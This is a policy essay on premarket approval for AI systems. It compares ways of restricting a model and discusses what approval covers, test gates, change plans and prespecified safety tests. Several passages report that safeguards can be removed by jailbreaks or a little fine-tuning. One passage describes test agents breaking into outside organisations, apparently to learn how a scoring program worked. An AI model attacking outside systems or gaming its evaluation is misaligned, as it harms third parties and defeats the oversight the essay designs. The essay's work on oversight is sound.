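| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit breaking | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 26% | 100% | 64% |

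The last column matters most for an approved list. The fine-tuned model refused nearly everything it had been trained to refuse, but it answered about half of the new kinds of request, so it was closer to having a blacklist than the whitelist its developers wanted. In other experiments, fine-tuning worked considerably better with a more varied set of refusals. The ranking of the methods is only approximate because results varied a lot between tasks. Newer models probably follow a system prompt better than this one did.

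The restrictions did not make the model worse at its permitted tasks. Fine-tuning raised its score from 0.15 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the training included good answers. Circuit breaking left the score about the same. The model became less useful because it wrongly refused some permitted requests.

Wrong refusals matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. Suppose a repair takes 30 steps and a classifier checks each one. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1 percent of proper steps, and the errors are independent, the agent finishes about 74 percent of its repairs without interruption. At the probe's rate of 4 percent, the agent would finish 29 percent. A sponsor would have to check less often, accept a looser threshold, or let the agent try a different step after a block.

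None of these methods is secure against a determined user, because people keep finding ways to make models ignore their instructions and refusals, or to get past classifiers. Further training may also remove the restrictions. Yunis and colleagues concentrated on prompts and did not measure how much retraining their restrictions could withstand, but scasper cites experiments in which as few as ten training examples undid a model's safety training. scasper describes fine-tuning as a thin wrapper around abilities that remain in the model. That is consistent with the IBM results, in which fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's internal activity only towards the end of a request, while circuit breaking changed it throughout.

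### An output check with a guarantee

The rejection rates in the table hold only for the requests that the researchers tried. A regulator might prefer a limit that holds for every possible request. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) present VALID, an output check that provides such a limit. They call the approach domain certification.

VALID uses two language models. A capable general model writes an answer, and a much smaller guide model, trained only on text from the permitted subject, calculates how likely it would have been to write the same answer. If the general model was much more likely to write the answer than the guide was, the answer is probably off topic and the system discards it. The system can try again a fixed number of times before it declines the request.

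In symbols, let *x* be the request and *y* an answer of *N* tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. *L*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the general model gives this answer to this request, and *G*(*y*) is the probability that the guide gives it. The system accepts the answer only if

*L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*),

where the sponsor chooses *k*, and a smaller *k* makes the check stricter. The guarantee follows almost immediately. If the general model's probability is above this limit, the system rejects the answer. If it is below the limit, the general model rarely writes the answer to begin with. Either way, the user receives that answer with a probability no higher than the limit, or *T* times the limit if the system makes up to *T* attempts. The guide never sees the request, so no clever wording can raise the limit.

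For example, if the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic answer a probability of 0.01, *G*(*y*) is 10^-40. With *k* set to 2, the limit is about 10^-28.

That number offers limited reassurance, because any particular sentence of 20 tokens is improbable and a forbidden answer can be phrased in a vast number of ways. A million forbidden answers with a limit of one in ten billion each could add up to a risk of one in ten thousand. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the sum over all forbidden answers, so they report the worst case in a finite test set. A regulator should read their certificate as a limit on the probability of each tested answer, not on the probability that the model gives any off-topic answer.

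They tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the general model and ordinary questions on other topics, such as geography, as the off-topic material. Without the check, the model scored 73.4 percent on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers. With a limit of one in 100,000 for every off-topic answer in the test set, the score fell to 66.7 percent because the check rejected some correct answers, and with a limit of one in ten billion, it fell to 47.7 percent. The guide performed much worse than the general model when it answered by itself, which supports Casper's worry about models trained only on selected text.

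The guarantee also holds after further training of the general model, because the limit depends only on the guide and the settings. But the check is separate software, so anyone with the general model's weights can run the model without it.

VALID is better at recognising a topic than a purpose. The guide checks the answer without the question, so a tax chatbot asked how often to shower could reply "once a year", because that is a normal answer about tax returns. The guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. For the repair agent, VALID could probably block recipes and legal advice, but it would be much less useful for distinguishing a permitted test of a security repair from forbidden attack code.

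### Removing knowledge from the model

A more durable restriction would leave the model without the ability. In unlearning, the developer tries to remove the ability after the main training. The developer trains the model on text about the unwanted subject in a way that disrupts its processing of that subject, and includes other text to preserve the rest of its abilities. In data filtering, the developer removes text about the subject from the training data before training.

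O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, carried out a large test of filtering. They wanted a model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured this with harmless questions about neighbouring topics. Their filter had two stages:

- A keyword search flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents.
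- A classifier read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4 percent of the collection used in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full collection and some on filtered versions.

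The filtered models did far worse on the hazardous questions. When they had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the filter also discarded a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts its precision at 44 percent, so more than half of what it flagged was not hazardous.

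The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. In a milder test that may be more relevant to ordinary customers, the researchers trained the models on general encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while filtering was unaffected. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to.

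The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held against further training and a supplied passage together. Vulnerability to supplied passages is a serious weakness in any product that can search the internet. The results concern factual knowledge in fairly weak models, so they do not show how much filtering would reduce a frontier model's ability to help with an actual weapon.

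Two later experiments tested ways to keep more of the harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

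Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering in wasted computing power. On medical text, the filtered model was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, although 1.8 billion parameters is still very small by current standards. Filtering also withstood hostile retraining ten times better than a leading unlearning method. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model. This answers a common worry that a model has to understand a danger to decline it.

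Shilov and colleagues addressed the problem of documents that the filter misses. They reserved a small part of the network for biology and let text labelled as biology change only that part. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. What the model learned from unlabelled biology text also tended to end up in that part, so some labelling errors did less damage than they would have with filtering. The method removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, but needed about 6 percent more computation for the same general ability. Retraining the model to an ordinary model's level in biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after an unlearning method. Retraining after strict filtering also took 92 million tokens, but the filtering had removed medicine, chemistry and earth science as well.

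The experiments suggest an awkward trade-off for premarket approval. The most durable methods remove a subject the developer named in advance, so they enforce a list of forbidden subjects. The methods that can enforce a list of approved uses mostly operate outside a general model, or in a thin layer of fine-tuning, and are easier to remove.

Filtering may also work less well for software attacks than for biology. Knowledge about dangerous pathogens is concentrated in a small share of documents, whereas finding a security hole depends heavily on understanding code, which a repair agent also needs to do. A sponsor could remove texts about attack techniques, but the model might still be able to work some of them out from its understanding of code.

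### One model with removable parts

Some customers have a good reason to use a dangerous ability. For example, a hospital's security team needs to find holes in the hospital's own software. A sponsor could train a separate model for each group of customers, but that would be extremely expensive at frontier scale. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single model with removable parts, called GRAM.

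GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. Text on a subject always trains the matching module and only sometimes changes the shared core, which learns mainly from everything else. The operator can later run the core with any combination of modules. In one experiment, researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With a module switched off, the model performed about as poorly on that module's subject as a model trained without the subject's text, while its general performance stayed close to normal. Training the five versions took a fifth as much compute as training five separate models.

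How much a model forgets depends on how distinct the subject is. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, switching off the module for stories about deadlines left the model predicting those stories as well as an ordinary model does 61 percent of the way through training. Filtering those stories out of the training data gave a similar figure, 65 percent, presumably because the other stories teach much of the same language. Cybersecurity and general programming also overlap, though the figure there would probably differ.

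The test of later training was also small. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but the researchers used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect more retraining to restore some of the removed knowledge. A sponsor would also have to delete the sensitive modules before giving anyone the weights, since a customer could otherwise switch those modules on.

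### Access for verified users

AI companies already offer different levels of access to cybersecurity abilities, without waiting for modular models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, announced safeguards for all users and a pilot programme for trusted defenders. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in April the company expanded the programme to thousands of verified professionals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is fine-tuned for defensive work and refuses fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

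The shift happened because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. A model that cannot find security holes is safer in a criminal's hands but nearly useless to a hospital's security team. By verifying users, the sponsor can keep this ability in the model and choose who has access to it.

The programme also restricts what those users may do. OpenAI limits access to approved staff and internal work, and customers may not resell access or build it into products for others. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and their planned work.

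Anthropic, another AI company, was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It offered the model only to selected organisations, for defensive security work.

Drug law offers a precedent for this. When the FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, it allowed sales only through a programme in which doctors, pharmacists and patients had to register. An AI regulator could approve a model for registered users and set the criteria for registering. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the criteria for their programmes themselves.

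A company can verify who a customer is more easily than what the customer does. An employee of a real security firm can misuse an account or lose control of it, and a request to examine a program may not show who owns the program. Tarre's figures show how large OpenAI's programme has become, but a regulator would also need to know how many unsuitable applicants the checks turn away and how quickly OpenAI notices misuse.

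A company can also combine verified access with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could run a filtered model for everyone and let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. The model's ability to use supplied text is a weakness when anyone can supply it, but would be useful here. The company could withdraw access to the database within minutes, whereas it cannot remove knowledge from weights people have already downloaded.

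### Restricting the software-repair agent

The sponsor of the repair agent would probably combine several of these methods. Some of its most effective restrictions would be outside the model. For example, an agent in a properly built sandbox without internet access cannot attack a stranger's server, however capable it is. The table lists conditions that a regulator could attach to an approval and what a customer could do about each.

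| Restriction | Possible condition of approval | Could a customer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The sponsor uses a fixed text and reports changes | Easily, if the customer can edit it |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | The agent stays below set rates of wrong acceptance and wrong refusal | Yes, if the customer can train the model further |
| Classifiers and output checks | The sponsor runs them on its own servers for every task | Not by changing settings, unless the customer runs the model itself |
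| Filtered training data | The sponsor removes named subjects before training and keeps records | Only with considerable retraining, or by supplying the missing text |
| Sandbox and tool limits | The agent has no internet access and no passwords to other systems | Yes, if the customer operates the sandbox |
| Verified access | The sponsor checks each organisation and can end its access | Not directly, but its staff could share accounts |

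An approval condition that relies on fine-tuning should specify results instead of a technique, because the same technique performed very differently across models and tasks in the experiments by Yunis and colleagues. It should also limit both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. If it limited only wrong acceptances, a sponsor could meet it with an agent that refuses half of its proper work. A condition that relies on a classifier or a sandbox must also specify who operates it, because it offers no protection if the customer can switch it off.

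Customers will have legitimate reasons to change the agent. A bank might want to fine-tune it on the bank's own code, but even harmless training of that kind can weaken refusals. The regulator could forbid customer fine-tuning, or require the sponsor to do it and repeat the scope tests before the bank uses the new version.

The technical methods cannot enforce some of the exclusions in the use statement. A file that calculates doses may belong to an insulin pump or to a teaching exercise, and the code may not show which. The sponsor could ask each customer to declare what its software controls, check the declaration when it verifies the organisation, and block repositories that the customer has not registered. To enforce the exclusion of attack code, the sponsor would have to keep any test that reproduces an attack inside the sandbox and send the customer only the repair. This would make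 the agent less convenient for developers who want to rerun the test themselves.

If the sponsor released the agent's model with open weights, the approval could rely only on safeguards built into the weights. Filtering the training data has the best record among these, but it removes specified subjects, so it could not confine the model to repairing Python and Java code.

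## Which object needs approval, and when a changed model needs it again

Many of the repair agent's restrictions are separate from its model, so an approval has to specify which of them it covers. A drug regulator can start from a molecule, which is the same in every pill. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's system is workable partly because it regulates an identifiable unit. They doubt that frontier AI has such a unit, because companies throughout the distribution chain can modify a system and change its risks. The FDA can also combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug, but regulators may learn little about a new version of a model from an incident with the previous one.

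### Weights, safeguards, product or developer

The narrowest unit of approval is the set of weights. An inspector could identify it with a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single number. But a hash is a poor guide to how the model behaves. Rounding the weights to save memory changes the hash, though it may hardly affect the answers. A new prompt or tool can make the model much more capable without changing the hash at all. In *Certified Safe* (2024), Salvador gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step and improved the results of existing models as soon as researchers discovered it.

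A regulator could instead approve the model together with its safeguards, such as refusals, classifiers and a fixed prompt. This approach suits a chatbot that one company trains and hosts, but it leaves out tools and the surrounding software, which matter a great deal for an agent.

Approval of the complete product would cover these, and only a complete product has the specific users and tasks that a use statement describes. The FDA takes this approach to medical devices. But if only products needed approval, a developer could use a model internally without any review. Thousands of products may also rely on the same model, and each sponsor would have to repeat the tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

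The last candidate is the developer. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019) refers to a pilot programme in which the agency would assess a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence" and consider it when reviewing the company's software. The pilot ended in 2022, when the FDA concluded that it would need new powers from Congress. Approving the company works well when models are updated often, because the permission does not depend on a version. However, it provides no evidence about a particular model, and a careful company can still train a model it does not fully understand.

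A workable regime would probably need to approve both models and products. The regulator would assess each frontier model, with its safeguards, for dangers that do not depend on how it is used, and each product for its intended use. The repair agent's sponsor could then rely on the model's approval for the general dangers and concentrate on the agent's tools, sandbox and repairs. Salvador's scheme covers only the model and leaves products to other rules.

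### Thresholds for coverage

No regulator could review every model, so the law needs a threshold. The most common choice is training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance, and it correlates with risk. It is also hard to hide, because large training runs take a large data centre and a lot of money. Salvador sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure from President Biden's executive order. No model had reached that figure when *Certified Safe* appeared. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses the same figure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

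Developers keep learning to do more with less compute. Mistral-7B, a model from late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021 on a standard test of knowledge with one-fortieth as many parameters. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. To keep covering that ability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, and the number of applications would grow. Salvador considers this one of the scheme's most serious unsolved problems.

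A capability threshold is more closely related to the danger than a compute threshold. For example, the law could cover any model that can attack a company's network without human help. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, and a developer that wants to avoid coverage has a reason to test half-heartedly. A sensible compromise is to require capability tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and to require approval if the results reach the capability threshold.

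Some laws also consider the developer's revenue, which is easy to verify. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small firms, but revenue indicates a company's ability to pay for compliance more than the danger of its model. For example, a well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it sells anything.

None of these thresholds would necessarily cover the repair agent. Its sponsor may have little revenue, and may use little compute because it adapts a model that another company trained. A threshold based on the risk of the use would cover the agent if, for example, the sponsor wanted to offer it for software in power grids. But that threshold alone would not cover a model still in training with no stated use.

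### The gates in "Certified Safe"

Salvador based the scheme on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would review a model at several points, which Salvador calls gates, and the developer could not continue until the agency agreed.

At the first gate, the developer reports how much compute it plans to use for training, including fine-tuning. It does this while designing the model, after consulting the agency informally. Most projects fall below the compute threshold and need nothing further, but the agency may keep a project in the approval process if it is slightly below the threshold or has an unusual design.

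To start training, the developer needs a training authorization. The application describes the model's architecture, its data, the timetable, the planned deployment, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. The developer must also predict the model's test scores at several checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the predictions. The developer has reason to be accurate, because predictions that are too high bring expensive security requirements and predictions that are too low can lead to a pause. The board could stop a run if, for instance, the model matched the best existing models a third of the way through and seemed likely to improve much further.

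During training, the agency and the developer prepare the final review. The agency takes the lead on a "certification basis", which lists the requirements for release, and the developer takes the lead on a certification plan, which describes an experiment for each requirement. Aviation requirements can be very specific. For example, emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 it set for the Airbus A380. Salvador does not attempt a list for AI and considers writing a complete one another serious unsolved problem. The developer passes this gate by submitting both documents and the trained model.

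In the last phase before release, the developer runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, retrain the model and repeat many of the tests, or narrow the planned deployment. If the agency approves the model, the developer receives a "model deployment card" that lists the permitted conditions of use, and any other deployment is illegal. The developer also receives instructions for continued safety, which cover later tests, incident reports and inspections.

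The training gate exists largely because a thief who copies a model's weights avoids every later gate. Salvador accepts that a first version of the scheme might cover only release and add the training gate when models become more attractive to thieves.

### What a gate at release leaves uncovered

Models can also cause harm during testing, which is another reason for earlier gates. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

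On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. A malicious software package from one of them, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Requiring approval before release would not have covered these tests, because the companies were not offering anything to customers. It might even increase the danger, since developers have to measure hazardous abilities to obtain approval, often with the safeguards switched off, and a demanding regulator would ask for more such tests.

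Drug law deals with the same problem by requiring a separate permission for trials. The sponsor must go through a 30-day FDA review and get an ethics committee's approval. Device studies also need a committee's approval, but only those that pose a significant risk need the FDA's as well.

An AI regulator could similarly require a permit for hazardous tests. Trial rules mainly protect participants, who have agreed to take part, but this permit would have to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to anything. It would therefore focus on containment, including network connections, the number of agents and how they communicate, live monitoring, and a named person who can stop the test. Reviewing the plans would not be enough to catch an incorrect setup like Anthropic's, so an inspector or an automated check should try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before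 the test begins.

A 30-day wait before every test would be unworkable for a company that runs tests every day, and it would delay the discovery of dangerous behaviour. The regulator could issue a standing permit for routine tests at an inspected facility and ask for a separate application only for riskier tests, such as testing many agents on cyberattacks without safeguards. Salvador similarly proposes letting the agency certify data centres in advance for models up to a given security level.

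Internal use needs its own rule, since a company could use an unreleased model to write its software or run its research. Salvador treats internal use as a form of deployment that requires approval, with fewer tests for harms such as bias if only trusted employees have access. This gate is one of the hardest to enforce, because a company can use a finished model on its own servers without attracting much attention. The training gate is the easiest to enforce, because officials can detect a large training run from its demand for chips, but it comes before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

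### Changes that the regulator approves in advance

Once the regulator has approved a version, the sponsor will want to improve it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a medical device maker generally has to file a new submission for a significant change. A 510(k) device needs one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the intended use. The rule for a device with premarket approval is stricter and generally covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

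These rules are poorly suited to software that learns from new data. The FDA suggested an alternative in 2019. It divided changes into those that affect performance, those that affect the inputs, such as scans from another manufacturer's machine, and those that affect the intended use. A maker would describe in the original application the changes it expected and its method for making them safely. Changes within this "region of potential changes" would need no new application.

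The region could include some new uses. A maker might plan to extend a device from adults to children once it had the data, or from detecting early signs of a disease to helping with a definite diagnosis. But the FDA would not let a program for managing scar healing become one for diagnosing melanoma, because a mistake about cancer is much more serious than one about a scar.

Congress authorised these change control plans in 2022. The FDA completed its guidance on plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

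- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The plan can cover changes that engineers make by hand or that software makes automatically. The FDA can require the maker to notify the agency if the device stops working as intended under the plan. Minor changes that don't need a new submission stay outside the plan, and the maker only has to document or report them.

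The maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose a lung disease, for example, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity, the rates of correctly identifying people with and without the disease. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The maker also had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

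Few makers have used the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 percent. The two counts are hard to reconcile and may rest on different samples, but in both, most devices had no plan.

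The reasons are unclear. According to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), Dabek and colleagues thought the process was accessible to makers with different levels of experience and suspected unidentified barriers. Many makers may not intend to change their products much. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that devices generally stay locked after authorisation. AI companies update their models much more often, so they would have a stronger reason to write such plans.

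The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. A "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. If a definition as vague as "improvements to the model" were enough, the repair agent's sponsor could replace almost the whole product without another review.

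### Five changes to the repair agent

A useful plan for the agent would list the permitted changes and the tests for each. The table shows how the plan might treat five common changes.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Evidence before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Usually, if the task, tools and exclusions stay the same | All scope tests and a sample of repair tests |
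| New tool | Yes, for a tool that works only inside the sandbox; no, for one that reaches the internet | Tests of the sandbox and of the tool in combination with the others |
| Further training | Yes, with limits on the data and method | All repair and scope tests, with the original pass marks |
| Replaced base model | Perhaps for a minor update; otherwise the sponsor needs a new application | A complete new set of results |
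| New use | Rust programs, if the plan names them and sets the tests; no excluded use | Repair tests in Rust, including unfamiliar projects |

A new prompt can affect every answer. The scope tests are automated, so the sponsor can repeat all of them overnight with little effort. Adding a tool that downloads software packages would be a serious change, because it would connect the agent to the outside world and break a central condition of the approval.

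Further training can cause a slow decline that comparisons between consecutive versions don't reveal. If the plan allows each update to be one percentage point worse than the previous version, the agent could lose ten points over ten updates while passing every test. The plan should therefore require a comparison of each update with a fixed standard, as the Fibresolve plan did, and with the previous version.

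Even a little training can weaken a model's refusals, so the amount of training is not a reliable measure of how much the model has changed. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a general-purpose model should count as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That is a reasonable test of who has done most of the work, but the repair agent's plan should require tests after every round of training, however small.

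Replacing the base model comes closest to creating a new product. The old test results would not apply, even if the new model scored higher on every public benchmark, because it might fail on different bugs or be better at escaping the sandbox. The sponsor could still save time by reusing its tests and use statement. The base model's developer may force the change by withdrawing the old version, so the sponsor's contract with the developer should require advance notice.

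### When one firm builds the model and another deploys it

The repair agent's sponsor controls the prompt, tools and sandbox, but probably does not know what data the base model was trained on or how its developer tested it. Carpenter and Ezell see a dilemma because a regulator may want to approve deployers' decisions, which affect the risk, but deployers often lack the expertise, money and access to test rigorously.

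Each party should, as far as possible, be responsible for what it controls. The sponsor would be responsible for the use statement, the sandbox and the evidence that the complete agent works. The developer of the base model would be responsible for its statements about the model's training and known weaknesses, and for warning the sponsor before it changes anything. A customer that operates the sandbox itself would be responsible for the sandbox's settings.

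Suppose the base model's developer updates the model without notice and the agent starts inserting security flaws into its repairs. The developer would be at fault for the unannounced change, but the sponsor should also have used a fixed version and checked the repairs regularly. If a customer connects the sandbox to the internet against the sponsor's instructions, the customer is mostly responsible, but the sponsor would still have to explain why the agent kept running when it could have detected the connection.

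The AI Act requires a company that supplies components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. An approval regime needs a comparable rule, because a small sponsor has little bargaining power against a frontier developer. The developer could give confidential material directly to the regulator, much as a supplier can in the FDA's master file system. If the developer refused, the regulator could decline to approve products built on its model.

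### What approval can mean for open weights

If anyone can download a model's weights, the regulator can withdraw approval but cannot recall the model. It can order American companies to stop hosting the weights or using the model in their products, but copies on private computers and foreign servers will remain. Changing the approved version is equally difficult, because users can keep the old one.

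The regulator would also have to consider every version of the model that other people could easily make. Salvador proposes that developers test a model with the methods its users will have, including fine-tuning if the weights are open. A realistic test would give skilled attackers the weights, a budget and several weeks to remove the safeguards. The result would only be valid for attacks within that budget, and attacks become cheaper as methods improve, so the regulator would need a large margin of safety.

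A staged release would make the decision less risky. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers, where it can observe misuse and withdraw access. If the evidence was still good after, say, a year, it could apply to publish the weights. The delay would reduce the benefits for researchers and small companies that want to run and inspect the model themselves. A regulator should also consider whether an equally capable model is already available for download, because the delay would then achieve little.

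A regulator can still approve products built on a model after its weights are public. The repair agent's sponsor could build on a fixed copy of an open model and apply for approval of the complete agent. In one respect this would be easier than using a hosted model, because the original developer could not change or withdraw the sponsor's copy. The approval would cover only the sponsor's agent, not anyone else's use of the same weights.

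## What prespecified safety tests can and cannot show

Once a regulator settles which version of the repair agent it is judging, it needs evidence about how that version behaves. The sponsor produces most of this evidence and can make it look better than it is by rerunning a test that went badly, leaving out a difficult group of tasks, or deciding afterwards that a doubtful result was a success. Prespecification removes these choices by fixing the uses, tests, scoring rules and pass marks before anyone sees a result.

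### What a test protocol fixes

A protocol is the written plan for a test. The table lists what it should fix, with an example for the repair agent.

| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement that a good result would support | In normal use, the agent tries to get out of its sandbox in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Population of inputs | The requests that the claim covers, and how testers choose among them | Bug reports from Python and Java projects at many organisations, which testers pick at random |
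| Endpoint | The outcome that testers measure | Any attempt to open a network connection or read files outside the agent's copy of the repository |
| Scoring rule | How testers count unclear, incomplete or dishonest runs | An attempt counts as a failure even if the sandbox blocks it, and so does a run with an incomplete log |
| Pass mark | The result that the sponsor needs | No failures in 30,000 tasks |
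| Number of attempts | How often the sponsor may run each task or enter a new version | One run per task; the sponsor reports every series of tests it starts |
| Model version | The exact object under test | One set of weights with a fixed prompt, tools and sandbox settings |

The sponsor can explore as much as it likes before it files the protocol, but those early results do not count towards approval. Testers can also report dangers they had not planned to look for. If the agent deletes a customer's files during the sandbox test, the regulator should take that seriously even though the protocol has no endpoint for it.

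AI evaluations often lack this precision. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, which wrote that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". A protocol makes the sponsor specify at the start what the test will measure, but the endpoint may still be a poor measure of what the regulator cares about. For example, an agent that never tries to leave its sandbox could pass the test in the table while inserting security flaws into every repair.

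### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine provides some evidence on whether prespecification changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded. All measured cardiovascular risk, disease or death. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent).

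All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered in advance with ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where investigators must name their main outcome before they have results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have counted as successes, which is not far from the old rate.

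Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. Every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved over the period, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out one other explanation, that later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed.

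Research in other fields has found that registering studies in advance makes less difference. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, which looked at trials of new cancer drugs, found that registered trials were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, possibly because sponsors registered early the trials they expected to go well. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered psychology studies had positive results no less often than others, although they had larger samples.

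Registered reports are a stricter arrangement, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees, before the results exist, to publish the study. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, they tend to contain fewer positive findings than ordinary papers. In a comparison of 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, 353 researchers rated the methods of the registered reports as considerably more rigorous.

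A regulator would have at least as much influence as such a journal. It could demand changes to the protocol before testing begins and require sponsors to register every test, not only the promising ones. The cancer study suggests that a registry without those powers might achieve little.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose the repair agent gets through all its tests without a failure. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time is the solution of

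(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes all *n* of its safety tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the sponsor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. By the same calculation, a drug trial with 3,000 patients and no case of a particular side effect only rules out a rate above about 1 in 1,000.

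AI sponsors have an advantage here because they can run many copies of a model at once. If every repair took the full two hours that the use statement allows, 30,000 repairs would take one copy 60,000 hours, but 1,000 copies could finish them in two and a half days.
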